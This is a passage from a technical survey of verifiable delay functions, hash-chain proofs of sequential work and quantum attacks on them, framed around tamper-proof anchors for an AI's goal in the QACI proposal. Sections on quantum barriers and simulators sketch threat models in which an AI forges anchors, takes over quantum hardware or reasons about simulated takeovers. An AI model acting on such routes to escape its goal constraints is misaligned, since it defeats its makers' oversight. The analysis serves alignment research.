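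This argument requires *statistical uniqueness*, meaning that for almost every possible oracle, the checker would accept only one output. Proofs of two different outputs must then conflict somewhere, as proofs of "yes" and "no" do.

VDFs usually offer only *computational uniqueness*. The checker might accept other outputs, but nobody can feasibly find them. Two proofs no longer have to conflict, so an attacker could keep making queries without learning anything useful. Guan and colleagues overcame this problem with an attacker who repeats the following steps:

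1. Invent a complete set of oracle answers that agrees with everything learned so far.
2. Run the slow computation with the invented answers and record the output.
3. Send all the queries from that run to the real oracle in a single round.

If the recorded output is wrong, the round will usually reveal a new answer to one of the queries that the checker would make for the right output. When it does not, a second attacker could mix the invented answers with the real ones to find another output that the checker accepts, but computational uniqueness means that this almost never succeeds. The checker makes only s queries, so at most s rounds can reveal a new answer to one of them. After about 3s rounds, the most common output is therefore the right one, except with a small probability.

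If the checker makes 1,000 queries, the attacker needs about 3,000 rounds instead of a trillion. Each round may contain up to a trillion queries, so the attack saves time but not total work.

The random oracle model counts only queries and ignores all other computation. On a real machine, running the slow computation with invented answers could take as long as running it honestly, so the theorem does not give a forger a practical shortcut for SHA-256. The theorem shows that a random oracle alone cannot support a proof that a VDF is secure. It also rules out *black-box* constructions from one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and from collision-resistant hash functions. A black-box construction uses only a function's inputs and outputs, not its code.

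Mahmoody, Smith and Wu had already proved a similar result in 2020 for *perfect* uniqueness, where no oracle allows a second acceptable output. Guan and colleagues' theorem did not cover VDFs whose setup involves secret random choices, such as the primes behind an RSA modulus. *Impossibility of VDFs in the ROM* (Abusalah, Azari and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to those VDFs, even if the setup requires a lot of computation.

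Proofs of sequential work escape the theorem because they have no unique output. Two valid proofs for the same input don't have to conflict, and the attacker has no fixed list of the checker's queries to uncover. Guan and colleagues' results leave these possibilities in the random oracle model:

| Outputs that the checker accepts | Guaranteed delay | Guaranteed total work only |
|---|---|---|
| Only one, for almost every oracle | Impossible | Impossible |
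| Possibly several, but nobody can find a second | Impossible | Open question |
| Several that are easy to find | Possible (proof of sequential work) | Possible (ordinary proof of work) |

The theorem doesn't rule out VDFs that rely on another assumption, such as those based on repeated squaring in a group of unknown order. It also doesn't rule out a hash chain with a succinct argument that refers to the hash function's code, because that construction isn't black-box. A designer who wants the anchor to be a single output that anyone can check quickly therefore needs more than a good hash function. A document with a proof of sequential work attached avoids the extra assumptions.

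### Delay functions from weaker assumptions

Abram and colleagues looked for the weakest assumptions that would still produce a delay. Their *delay function* is slow to compute even with many processors, but it does not have to be quick to check. They prove that one exists under two assumptions:

- One-way functions exist.
- Some yes-or-no problem has circuits of polynomial size that solve it, but no circuit with a short longest path solves it on every input.

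The second assumption concerns only the hardest inputs, and nobody has to know which problem satisfies it. If any existing candidate for a delay function is secure, so is theirs, and it could remain secure even if every existing candidate failed.

The construction closely follows earlier work on time-lock puzzles by Nir Bitansky and colleagues. Their puzzle disguises a program so that the solver cannot tell what it computes. Anyone who could solve every such puzzle quickly could disguise a program for the hard yes-or-no problem as a puzzle, solve it early and read off the answer. This would contradict the assumption that the problem has no fast parallel solution. Bitansky and colleagues needed indistinguishability obfuscation, a powerful but much less practical tool, to get standard time-lock puzzles. Abram and colleagues avoid it by aiming for a delay function instead.

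The function's output can't be checked quickly on its own. The function becomes a VDF only with a suitable succinct proof system, which adds its own assumptions and overhead. The result also gives little help in choosing a delay for a real anchor. Its second assumption concerns what happens as inputs grow and doesn't identify the hard problem, so a designer can't use it to work out how many steps will hold back a particular forger for a year.

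Abram and colleagues also show how to build a public randomness beacon, one of the main uses of VDFs, without VDFs, using time-lock puzzles and standard cryptographic tools. Each block of a blockchain contains a puzzle that hides a random value, and each beacon value is a hash of the solutions to the last several puzzles. At least one of those puzzles must come from an honest participant, and a dishonest participant must be unable to solve it before the later blocks appear. An anchor could take its fresh input from such a beacon, but the puzzles still rely on an assumption about sequential computation.

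### Weaknesses that AI found in deployed cryptography

Attackers now include AI systems. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two attacks that researchers found with the model Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a recent digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The other is a new attack on a version of the AES cipher with fewer rounds than the version in use. Neither attack affected any production system.

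The announcement of 5 December concerned cryptography already in use. On 2 December, three US agencies had said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries "that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive networks to move faster to quantum-resistant cryptography (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). A day later, Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. He would not identify the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

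Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in their joint statement that they had made these discoveries. They said the findings don't affect the post-quantum standards set by NIST, the US standards agency, or pose an immediate threat to the public. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates, and have moved up the migration of their own systems by several years, to the first half of 2027. NIST (2026) also expressed confidence in those standards and called for a faster transition, without naming any affected algorithm.

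Everything more specific is unconfirmed. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects the main accounts. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography are affected. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the government's guidance that the discovery might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. The security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a source that one such curve, P-256, was broken in the cryptographers' sense of the word.

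Whether RSA is affected matters for delay functions because a fast way to factor RSA moduli would let a forger skip repeated squaring. An attack limited to elliptic curves would not allow this, and neither attack would directly shorten a hash chain. None of the public statements mentions delay functions or proofs of sequential work, and no public source connects the discoveries to anchors for an AI's goal.

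The announcement still weakens the case for relying on recent assumptions. Researchers have studied the main public-key systems for decades, with strong incentives to break them, but missed weaknesses that AI models then helped to find. Sequential functions have had far less scrutiny, and the forger in QACI might be an AI at least as capable as these models.

More scrutiny by AI could eventually make the surviving assumptions more trustworthy. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who argues that now is the best time for AI to become good at breaking cryptography, because the world is already replacing its old algorithms. But this benefit depends on researchers publishing what they find. According to Soghoian, Reuters reported on 6 December that the National Security Agency had halted the AI companies' cryptography research and wanted to see the results of any future work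 first. If attacks stay secret, the lack of a published attack on a delay function is weaker evidence that the function is safe.

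## What quantum computers break and what they leave standing

Repeated squaring is slow only for someone who doesn't know the order of the group. A large quantum computer could find that order, which would let a forger skip a year of squaring. A hash chain has no such hidden number, so the forger would still have to compute it almost link by link.

### How Shor's algorithm removes the delay

Peter Shor's 1994 quantum algorithm for factoring looks for the period after which the powers of a number start to repeat. The creator of a time-lock puzzle uses the same period to skip the squarings.

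The algorithm works on *qubits*, which can be in a superposition of 0 and 1. Sixteen qubits can hold every whole number from 0 to 65,535 in superposition. For the earlier example, with a modulus of 253 and a starting value of 2, the steps are:

1. Put 16 qubits into an equal superposition of all exponents a from 0 to 65,535.
2. Compute 2^a modulo 253 in a second set of qubits, for all the exponents in one pass.
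3. Apply an operation called the quantum Fourier transform to the first set. The powers of 2 repeat every 110 steps, so almost everything cancels out except values near multiples of 65,536/110, or about 595.8.
4. Measure the first set. One likely result is 1,787, which is about three times 595.8.
5. On an ordinary computer, find the fraction closest to 1,787/65,536 with a denominator below 253. It is 3/110, so the period is 110.

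Some measurements give only a divisor of the period, in which case the forger runs the algorithm again.

Once the forger knows the period, they can reduce the exponent from 1,024 to 34 and get the output, 71, without the ten squarings. The period also reveals the factors of 253. Half of 110 is 55, and 2^55 leaves a remainder of 208 when divided by 253. The greatest common divisor of 208 − 1 and 253 is 23, one of the secret primes.

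The forger has to do this only once for each modulus, and the shortcut then works for any chain on any input. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) gives a computer-checked version of the attack on 2,048-bit RSA keys, in which each attempt fails at most half the time.

### Class groups

Class groups avoid RSA's trusted setup, but they don't resist quantum computers. Shor's method works in any finite group where a × b always equals b × a, if a computer can write each element in one standard form. *Quantum algorithms for algebraic problems* (2008) explains that the class groups of imaginary quadratic fields, the kind used for delay functions, meet this condition.

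Attacking a class group probably takes more quantum gates than factoring a modulus of the same size. *Imaginary Quadratic Class Groups and a Survey of Time-Lock Cryptographic Applications*, by van Baarsen, estimates that factoring an n-bit modulus takes on the order of n³ log n gates with practical methods of multiplication. For an n-bit discriminant, the estimate is n³ log² n or n⁴ log n, depending on how the circuit combines elements. At 2,048 bits, ignoring constant factors, that is 11 or about 2,000 times as many gates. Van Baarsen knew of no detailed circuit design for class groups like those for factoring.

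Once forgers know the group's order, they can also prove false outputs. Van Baarsen calculates that, for a random class group, they could use the group's order to find an element of order 3 with a probability of at least 29%. Such an element lets them pass Pietrzak's check with a false output about one time in three, so the output would no longer be unique.

Using larger numbers doesn't solve the problem. Van Baarsen cites an estimate that an RSA modulus would have to be about a terabyte long for reasonable security against quantum computers. With a discriminant of that size, a single group operation would take about 2^53 bit operations, and an honest prover would need to perform a long chain of these group operations.

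Class groups of more complicated number fields could make the attack harder. Barbulescu and Poulalion (2023), in *The special case of cyclotomic fields in quantum algorithms for unit groups*, calculate that the general attack on a field of degree m needs on the order of m^5 qubits, or 10^20 for a degree of 10,000. They advise against fields of small fixed degree, including quadratic ones, because the attack needs far fewer qubits there. But the attack would still work on higher-degree fields in principle, since *An efficient quantum algorithm for computing S-units and its applications* (2025) gives polynomial-time quantum algorithms for class groups in fields of any degree.

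van Baarsen describes one remaining use for quadratic class groups: choosing a new group for every computation and making the delay shorter than the quantum attack. For a 2,048-bit discriminant, the attack takes about as long as 21,500 successive group operations if quantum and ordinary computers work at the same speed. At a microsecond per operation, that is a fiftieth of a second. Real quantum computers would be much slower, so the safe delay could be longer.

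Even then, the checker has to start a timer when revealing the group and reject any answer that arrives late. An anchor can't work this way, because people who weren't present must be able to check it years later.

### Estimates for breaking 2,048-bit RSA

Existing quantum computers make too many errors to run Shor's algorithm on a real RSA modulus. Error correction combines many unreliable *physical* qubits into a single, more reliable *logical* qubit. The number of physical qubits needed therefore depends on the hardware and the error-correcting code as well as the algorithm.

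In 2019, Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that 20 million physical qubits could factor a 2,048-bit modulus in eight hours. In 2025, Gidney lowered the estimate to under a million qubits, with a running time of less than a week. In November 2026, Sharma and Lau improved the arithmetic again in *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues*. Their fastest design below a million physical qubits uses 1,450 logical qubits and would finish in 2.66 days.

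Other designs need far fewer qubits but rely on hardware that is harder to build. Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, estimate that 22,593 cat qubits would be enough. These are superconducting circuits with built-in protection against bit flips, which turn a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. Most of the team work for Alice & Bob, which develops cat qubits. The estimate assumes that a qubit goes about 100 years between bit flips, far longer than anyone has measured. With an hour between flips, the machine would need about 45,000 qubits.

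Another design, Pinnacle, needs fewer than 100,000 superconducting qubits. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) cautions that each qubit would need connections to ten others, many of them not close neighbours, and that such a machine might be harder to build than a larger one with a simpler layout.

| Published | Design | Physical qubits | Estimated time |
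|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Gidney and Ekerå | 20 million | 8 hours |
| May 2025 | Gidney | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| February 2026 | Pinnacle | Under 100,000 | Nearly a month |
| October 2026 | Pappalardo and colleagues | 22,593 | 3.14 days |
| November 2026 | Sharma and Lau, smaller machine | 997,192 | 2.66 days |
| November 2026 | Sharma and Lau, faster machine | 3.18 million | 16.2 hours |

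*Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) gives the lowest published number of qubits, but machines made of atoms are slow. Sharma and Lau estimate that two compact versions of this design would take about 25 and 110 years to run. A more parallel version would take 97 days.

These reductions came from better algorithms, error correction and machine layouts. Pappalardo and colleagues calculate that the number of qubits multiplied by the days of running time has fallen about 100,000-fold in fifteen years. AI now contributes as well. *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (2026) used a language model to search for better circuits. The resulting design needs fewer than a billion Toffoli gates, the most resource-intensive basic operation in these designs, compared with 6.5 billion in Gidney's 2025 design.

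### Quantum hardware at the end of 2026

No existing machine is close to these requirements. According to Quantum.world's *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026* (2026), the largest run in a recent experiment by Quantinuum and JPMorganChase used 12 logical qubits, built from 97 physical ones, and 2,132 two-qubit gates. The researchers did not claim that error correction protected the whole computation.

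The largest number of logical qubits in the recent reports is 70. *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes* (Rojas, 2026) describes a machine that used them for a task that would have taken supercomputers years. Not all logical qubits are equally useful, though. *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that 30 logical qubits from the company Infleqtion, made from 80 atoms, can detect errors but not correct them.

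Error rates are improving too. Hughes (2026), in *A new record in quantum error correction*, reports a record-low failure rate of 0.0005%, or one in 200,000, on Quantinuum's Helios processor. A week later, Rehman (2026), in *Quantinuum Demonstrates Real-Time GPU Decoding During Quantum Computation*, reports that Helios ran a computation with a universal set of error-corrected operations while ordinary chips worked out the corrections in real time. A machine that failed once in every 200,000 operations would still fail thousands of times in a computation with billions of them.

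Breaking RSA would take roughly 20 times the 70 logical qubits that Rojas reports, working reliably for days. Published estimates of this requirement have fallen so quickly that today's figures are a poor guide to how long the gap will last.

### Forging old proofs

Once somebody factors an RSA modulus, new proofs based on it are no longer evidence of age. If somebody builds a large enough quantum computer in 2040, a forger could use it to factor a modulus from 2026 in a few days. The forger could then write a new document and, within hours, attach a valid proof of fourteen years of squaring.

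A fresh beacon value in the input wouldn't expose the forgery, because the forger can look up the value from 2026. An honest proof would need a reliable record that it existed before the quantum computer did.

This matters because an AI's goal may have to stay secure for as long as the AI operates. If the goal accepts any document with a valid group-based proof, the anchor is safe only until somebody can break the group. Hash-based proofs avoid this risk because they don't depend on a group.

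### Grover's algorithm

The main quantum threat to hash functions is Lov Grover's search algorithm. A quantum state gives each possible outcome a number called an *amplitude*, and the probability of observing an outcome is the square of its amplitude. Each step of Grover's algorithm adds a small amount to the amplitude of the right answer. After q steps, the amplitude is roughly proportional to q, so the probability of success is proportional to q².

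An ordinary computer needs about 2^80 attempts to search 2^80 possibilities, but Grover's algorithm needs only about 2^40 steps, a quadratic speed-up.

Splitting the search among many machines speeds it up much less for quantum computers than for ordinary ones. If a million quantum computers share the 2^80 possibilities, each has about 2^60 to search, which takes about 2^30 steps. They finish only about a thousand times sooner than one would, whereas a million ordinary computers would finish a million times sooner. Chung, Fehr and colleagues (2020), in *On the Compressed-Oracle Technique, and Post-Quantum Security of Proofs of Sequential Work*, confirm an older result that no method of sharing the search does better. With k queries in each of q rounds, the chance of finding an m-bit target is at most proportional to kq²/2^m.

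Grover's algorithm doesn't shorten a hash chain, because computing a link isn't a search. The forger already knows the input to the next hash and needs one query to get the output. The algorithm does help a forger who skips part of a proof of sequential work and then searches for a root whose challenges miss the skipped part.

### Hash chains against a quantum forger

Quantum computers might still have some other way to shorten a chain. Blocki and colleagues proved that, with a random oracle, they don't. Their main theorem concerns H-sequences, in which each string contains the hash of the previous one. A quantum forger who makes q queries in total, spread over N − 1 rounds, produces an H-sequence of length N with a probability of at most

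64q³δλ/2^λ + 2N/2^λ

Here λ is the length of a hash output in bits, and no string in the sequence is longer than δλ bits. The probability is negligible as long as q is far below 2^(λ/3). For a tree with 2^40 leaves and 256-bit hashes, a forger who makes 2^64 queries succeeds with probability less than 2^−44. The bound reaches 1 at about 2^79 queries, which makes it useless from that point on.

A quantum computer can find two inputs with the same hash after about 2^(λ/3) queries, so a limit near that number is to be expected. An ordinary computer needs about 2^(λ/2). A longer hash is a simple remedy, since going from 256-bit to 384-bit outputs raises 2^(λ/3) from about 2^85 to 2^128.

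The theorem assumes that the forger reveals the whole sequence. For a plain chain, where the forger has to give only the last value, Blocki and colleagues prove a weaker bound. With 256-bit hashes and 2^40 links, that bound is greater than 1, so it guarantees nothing. A plain chain of that length therefore has less proven protection than a proof of sequential work, though this doesn't mean that an attack exists.

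Blocki and colleagues also show that the Cohen–Pietrzak proof remains secure when a hash selects the challenges. If a forger completes only a fraction 1 − α of the required rounds, the main part of their bound on the chance of success is

32q²(1 − α)^c

where c is the number of challenges. Against an ordinary forger, the corresponding bound grows with q, so a quantum forger calls for more challenges. The earlier example allowed a forger 2^92 attempts. To keep the chance of skipping a tenth of the work below one in 70 billion, the proof would need about 1,480 challenges instead of 843. With 384-bit hashes, it would be about 2.8 megabytes long.

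This calculation goes beyond the theorem in one respect, because Blocki and colleagues take all the challenges from a single hash output. A 384-bit hash and a tree with 2^40 leaves then give only nine challenges, and with so few, their bound gives no guarantee against a forger who skips a tenth of the work. A practical version would use several hashes, and somebody would have to extend the proof to cover it.

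Chung and colleagues independently proved comparable results. If a forger makes k queries in each of fewer than q rounds, the chance of producing a chain of q links is at most proportional to k³q³/2^m, where m is the hash length in bits. This bound holds even if the forger chooses where the chain starts. They also proved that the Cohen–Pietrzak proof is secure against quantum attacks.

### The compressed oracle

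Both teams use the *compressed oracle*, a method Mark Zhandry introduced. It builds on a simpler idea for forgers without quantum computers. When the oracle receives a new input, it picks a random output and adds the pair to a record that starts out empty. The forger can't tell this oracle from one whose outputs were all fixed in advance. After each round, the record shows how long a chain the forger has built, and one round almost never adds more than one link.

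The oracle can't simply write down a quantum forger's input, because the query may be a superposition of many inputs, and recording which one arrived would disturb it. Zhandry's solution puts the record into superposition as well. Each part of the superposition has its own short list of inputs and outputs, and everything else stays blank. Nobody reads the record until the forger has finished.

The proof then limits how much amplitude each round can move from notebooks without a forbidden chain to notebooks with one. Chung and colleagues show how to calculate this limit from ordinary probabilities. In a search for one particular output, if a round would succeed by luck with probability P, the amplitude it moves is at most √(10P). Over q rounds the total is at most q√(10P), which gives a probability of roughly 10q²P. An ordinary forger's chance is about qP, and the extra factor of q is Grover's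 quadratic gain.

### What the theorems assume

Both teams' theorems treat the hash function as a random oracle that accepts superpositions of inputs. A forger with a large enough quantum computer would have this kind of access to a real hash function, because they could run a public program such as SHA-256 on a superposition. As with any random-oracle proof, the theorems don't rule out a shortcut in SHA-256 itself.

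The theorems also measure time in rounds of queries rather than seconds, and they assume a limit on the total number of queries, so they don't cover a forger with unlimited processors.

### Candidates for a post-quantum VDF

Hash-based proofs of sequential work remain secure against quantum computers, but they allow several valid proofs for one input. A random oracle alone cannot provide a verifiable delay function (VDF), which has a single output that anyone can check quickly. In a 2025 talk on their impossibility theorem, Guan and colleagues said that existing VDFs rely on algebraic assumptions that are not secure against quantum computers. They suggested that a replacement would need more complex assumptions, such as lattice assumptions.

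*Isogenies* are maps from one elliptic curve to another, and following a long chain of them seems to require taking the steps one at a time. In 2019, Luca De Feo, Simon Masson, Christophe Petit and Antonio Sanso used such a chain as a delay function. Their method for quickly checking the result relies on pairings, another operation on elliptic curves, and a quantum computer can break it. Jorge Chávez-Saab, Francisco Rodríguez-Henríquez and Mehdi Tibouchi later replaced the pairings with a succinct argument, which would make the check secure against quantum computers. The delay still depends on nobody finding a faster way to follow the chain.

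Lattice-based designs have advanced further in practice, although one of their sequentiality assumptions has already failed. Michał Osadnik and colleagues built a working VDF called Papercraft, which can check a computation of almost six minutes in seven seconds. Checking is therefore about 50 times faster than computing, whereas checks for repeated squaring take a far smaller fraction of the original time.

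The third approach attaches a succinct hash-based proof, such as a STARK, to a slow function. VDF Alliance's *Post-quantum VDF challenge*, an undated draft, sets out what a practical system of this kind would have to achieve:

- The delay can be anything from about 17 seconds to three days.
- The proof is at most 200 kilobytes long, and a Raspberry Pi, a small and cheap computer, can check it in 20 milliseconds.
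- For the longest delays, the proof is ready within an extra 10% of the delay time.
- The proof has at least 80 bits of provable security against a quantum cheat and 120 bits against an ordinary one.

The draft's delay function repeatedly takes cube roots modulo a 126-bit prime, so even if its attached proof is secure, the function is probably vulnerable to the same parallel attack as VeeDo, which uses a prime of almost the same size. The rules allow a larger prime, which would make the attack harder.

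A chain of ordinary hashes avoids this weakness, but producing the proof takes much more computation. For now, a designer who wants protection against quantum forgers has to choose between that extra computation, a newer assumption about sequentiality, and a proof of sequential work without a unique output.

### Quantum computation as a barrier to the AI

QACI would use quantum computing to prevent forgery. In Leake and Persson's example of an expensive signature, the makers have a quantum computer and the AI that might try to forge the signature does not.

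A hard quantum computation could serve as a signature function only if it always gave the same output for the same input, which rules out tasks that produce random samples. Rojas says that no supercomputer could check the result of the 70-qubit calculation in a reasonable time, so such a task would also be hard for anyone else to verify. Factoring has a single answer that is easy to check, but no existing quantum computer can factor numbers too large for classical computers to factor.

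Van Baarsen describes the closest published construction, a delay function whose makers choose a class group and use a quantum computer to find its order. The order then serves as their trapdoor, as the factors of an RSA modulus would. Van Baarsen notes two drawbacks: the makers must keep the group secret until they have found its order, and finding it takes longer than the delay the function is meant to impose. No public source connects this construction with QACI.

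The barrier would fail if the AI found an efficient classical method for the same problem. Nobody has proved that factoring or computing the order of a class group is hard for classical computers, and AI systems have already found weaknesses in other well-studied cryptography.

It would also fail if the AI got access to a quantum computer. Keeping the first AI on classical hardware may not be enough, because Leake expects its single action to launch a better AI, which could build a quantum computer or take one over. The makers would also have to keep their own quantum computer, and any trapdoor they had computed with it, out of that AI's reach.

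## Forgers with unlimited processors or many quantum branches

A sequential function slows only forgers with a polynomial number of processors. The delay t must also grow more slowly than an exponential function of λ, and the forger still has a negligible chance of success. The function therefore doesn't stop a forger with one processor for every possible answer, or one who guesses and is right in a tiny share of quantum branches.

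### One processor for every possible output

Some delay functions are *efficiently decodable*, which means that a quick calculation recovers the input from the output. Anyone can therefore check an output without a separate proof. Boneh and colleagues point out that this also helps a forger with enough processors. Each processor decodes a different possible output and compares the result with the input. One of them finds the correct output in roughly the time of a single decoding, however long the honest computation takes.

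Short outputs are therefore dangerous. About a trillion processors would be enough to forge a 40-bit output. Boneh and colleagues conclude that the number of possible outputs must be larger than any polynomial in t.

With 256-bit outputs, the forger would need 2^256 processors, or about 1.2 × 10^77. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so a machine built from all of them would have fewer than a thousand atoms per processor. Signals would take billions of years to cross the machine, so a laptop doing the sequential work honestly would finish before the forger.

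A plain hash chain isn't decodable, so a processor holding a candidate for the last value couldn't check whether it was right. The same imaginary machine would still defeat the chain by pointer jumping, a textbook method. Each processor hashes one of the 2^256 strings, then looks up the hash of the result, which another processor has computed. This gives the value two links along. Later rounds reach four links along, then eight, so a chain of 2^40 links takes about 40 rounds. The random-oracle proof doesn't contradict this, because its bound on the forger's chance of success reaches 1 at about 2^128 queries, and this attack makes 2^256.

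A much smaller machine would break repeated squaring. Testing every possible 1,024-bit factor of a 2,048-bit modulus would take up to 2^1,024 processors, but known factoring methods need far less work.

A forger with one processor and one guess has a 2^−256 chance of guessing the correct output, provided that the outputs are spread evenly, which sequentiality alone doesn't guarantee. The definition of sequentiality does rule out any single output being correct for a noticeable share of inputs, because a forger could find that output in advance and submit it every time. But Boneh and colleagues show that the definition guarantees only unpredictability that grows with the logarithm of the security parameter λ, not with λ itself. A designer who wants the full 256 bits has to establish them in another way, for example by showing that no two inputs share an output.

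### A speed-up for every program

Pointer jumping works because each link in the chain is short. Patrick Dymond and Martin Tompa proved in 1985 that parallel machines can save time on any program for a Turing machine, a simple model computer that reads and writes one cell of a tape at a time. Mak (1993), in *Are Parallel Machines Always Faster Than Sequential Machines?*, reports that a parallel computer with shared memory can do T steps of any Turing machine in a time proportional to √T. Ignoring constant factors, a trillion steps would take only as long as a million steps done one at a time.

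A saving of that size would ruin any delay if a realistic number of processors could achieve it. A simple version of the argument shows why it can't:

1. Divide the tape into blocks of √T cells. In √T steps, the machine can't move beyond the blocks next to the one where it started.
2. The outcome of those √T steps therefore depends only on three blocks, the machine's position and its internal state. Assign one processor to every possible combination and let them all work out their outcomes at once, which takes about √T steps.
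3. Look up the outcome for the actual starting position, then for the position it leads to, and so on. Each lookup covers √T steps, so √T lookups complete the computation.

For a trillion steps, three blocks hold about three million bits, so the table needs more than 2^3,000,000 processors. Even the machine with 2^256 processors would be far too small. The number of processors needed grows exponentially with √T, and the theorem gives no reason to think a polynomial number would be enough.

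Mak also describes a smaller saving for alternating Turing machines, which are idealised parallel computers that can explore several choices at once. Dymond and Tompa showed that these machines can reduce a computation's time from T to about T/log T. Their proof relied on the tape being a straight line, so the saving might have been specific to slow tapes. Mak proved similar savings for machines with branching tapes, multidimensional tapes and ordinary random-access memory, and concluded that the advantage of parallel time is "an intrinsic property of the nature of computation". A better delay function therefore can't remove the need to limit the forger's processors.

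### Guessing in every branch

A quantum forger can cover every possible output without building extra processors. Measuring a qubit in an equal superposition gives 0 or 1 with equal probability. Under the many-worlds interpretation, both results occur, each in its own branch. Three such qubits give eight strings, each with an amplitude of 1/√8 and a weight of 1/8, the square of the amplitude. With n qubits, every n-bit string occurs in some branch, with an amplitude of 2^(−n/2) and a weight of 2^−n.

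If the forger needs a 256-bit output, one copy gets it immediately, in a branch with about 10^−77 of the total weight.

The forger can't choose to be that copy. A copy with the wrong string can't send a message to the branch with the right one, move there or give it more weight. Until the forger measures the qubits, interference can shift amplitude towards the right string, as in Grover's algorithm, but the gain is only quadratic. Somebody about to measure the qubits should expect to see the right string with probability 2^−n, just as with ordinary coins.

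Many-worlds therefore changes nothing for a person checking an anchor. The checker is also in one branch, and the chance that this branch contains a lucky guess is 2^−n.

The value of n can be smaller than the length of the file. QACI's signature is 2^31 bits long, and a forger who guessed every bit would succeed with a weight of about 10^−646,000,000. But suppose the makers ran a hash chain and then used a fast function to stretch its 256-bit result to the full length. A forger could guess those 256 bits and stretch them with the same function, which raises the weight to about 10^−77. Leake and Persson don't say how their hard-to-compute hash would fill its 2^31 bits, so the length alone doesn't show how hard the signature is to guess.

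### Can aliens forge any blob?

Unlike a human checker, QACI's formula covers all the branches at once. Some branch is certain to contain a lucky guess, so the danger depends on how much weight the formula gives it. The QACI papers leave open whether many-worlds would let unaligned alien superintelligences forge any blob or observation, and Leake asks for somebody with a better understanding of physics to consider the question. The dialogue describes the threat as aliens "bruteforcing blob generation using many-worlds".

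In Leake and Persson's sketch, a universal quantum computer runs every possible universe. The mass of a world-state is its squared amplitude multiplied by the inverse-square time factor behind the closest-in-time rule. Leake chose this factor over one that halves with every step because halving would make everything late in the computation exponentially unlikely, and Leake thinks being exponentially unlikely is what should count as not existing. The dialogue compares a polynomial amount of computation to doing something, and an exponential amount to "magically obtaining something out of the ether". By this standard, a blob that exists only because somebody guessed n bits correctly should hardly count.

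Honest data can also have a tiny weight. Suppose the makers create the random question by tossing n quantum coins. Every possible question then occurs in some branch with 2^−n of the original weight, and the formula contains just one of those questions. Aliens who toss n quantum coins get the same question with the same factor of 2^−n. The randomness prevents anyone from copying the question before it exists, but it doesn't increase the honest branch's weight relative to a guesser's. To be preferred over the guesser's copy, the honest question would have to be easier to locate or appear earlier.

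The signature gives more protection because the answer completely determines it. A person who writes an answer and runs the function gets the right signature in almost every branch, while a guesser loses a factor of two for every bit. Both comparisons follow from the weights in the sketch, but Leake and Persson don't make them.

For each location of the question, the formula also rescales the scoring functions it finds in the answers so that their weights add up to 1. Leake and Persson include this step so that a question doesn't lose influence because its answer is hard to find. An honest answer, if there is one, should still far outweigh a guessed one. But if the formula has located the question somewhere with no honest answer, the rescaling could give full weight to a forgery that exists only in a branch with 10^−77 of the weight.

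### Simulators who have to guess

Participants in an online debate about simulated AIs disagreed over similar arithmetic. They discussed whether a civilisation that survives the arrival of AI could protect people in other branches by running simulations of young AIs and rewarding those that spared their makers. An AI in a branch that was going badly might then behave well in case it was in a simulation.

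One side argued that the simulators don't know which AIs actually arise in the other branches. If they have to guess N bits about such an AI, the AI should consider the simulation 2^N times less likely than the real world. To compensate, the simulators would need to run about 2^N simulations, which would take more computation than they could ever have. The argument's supporters compared the task to predicting the positions of molecules in a gas that was once squeezed into a corner of its container. The simulators could easily draw a plausible arrangement, but almost none of the plausible arrangements would return to the corner if time ran backwards.

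The other side replied that the AI is just as uncertain about the real world. Suppose half of all civilisations survive and each survivor runs two simulations of an AI takeover. An AI that knows only this should assign a probability of 2/3 to being in a simulation. Learning the strength of gravity on its planet and the names of its makers shouldn't change those odds, because these details are as surprising in a real world as in a simulated one. The two sides didn't settle the matter, though they discussed betting $100 on it and letting judges decide.

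Both the debate and QACI weigh branches by squared amplitude. The argument for the factor of 2^−N adds a preference for simple explanations, under which describing a simulation takes extra bits to specify which of the possible simulations it is. QACI's formula has its own preference for short programs that locate a blob.

The debate is about what an AI should believe about its own situation, while anchors concern which data a formula should select, so the debate applies to anchors only by analogy. The factor of 2^−N applies more directly to a blob than to a simulation, because a simulation can differ from any real world and still be convincing, while a blob with one wrong bit doesn't match. The reply also has a counterpart here, since an honest question made by tossing quantum coins incurs the same factor of 2^−n as a guessed one.

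### If only the lucky branches counted

Guessing would be a perfect forgery method if the forger could discard every failed guess. Computer scientists call this imaginary power *postselection*, which means keeping only the runs of a computation in which a chosen event happens. Aaronson's *Quantum Computing, Postselection, and Probabilistic Polynomial-Time* gives the example of a logical formula with many variables. Someone with this power could find values that make the formula true by setting the variables at random and keeping only the runs in which it comes out true.

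A forger could do the same with a verifiable delay function by guessing an output and a proof, then keeping the runs in which the check passes. Even a plain hash chain would give no protection, because the forger could replace a year of successive steps with about one round of parallel checks. The forger would guess all the values in the chain, have a trillion processors check one link each, and keep the run in which every link was correct.

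Aaronson proves how much a quantum computer would gain from postselection. *PostBQP* is the class of yes-or-no problems that such a computer could solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error. *PP* is an older class, defined using ordinary computers that toss coins. It includes the problem of deciding whether more than half of the possible settings make a formula true. Aaronson's theorem is

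PostBQP = PP

A forger wouldn't need this much power. Finding one correct output requires a single successful guess, whereas PP involves comparing the number of successes with the number of failures. Aaronson's thesis, *Limits on Efficient Computation in the Physical World*, points out that guessing and postselecting is enough to solve NP-complete problems, the hardest of the problems whose solutions are quick to check.

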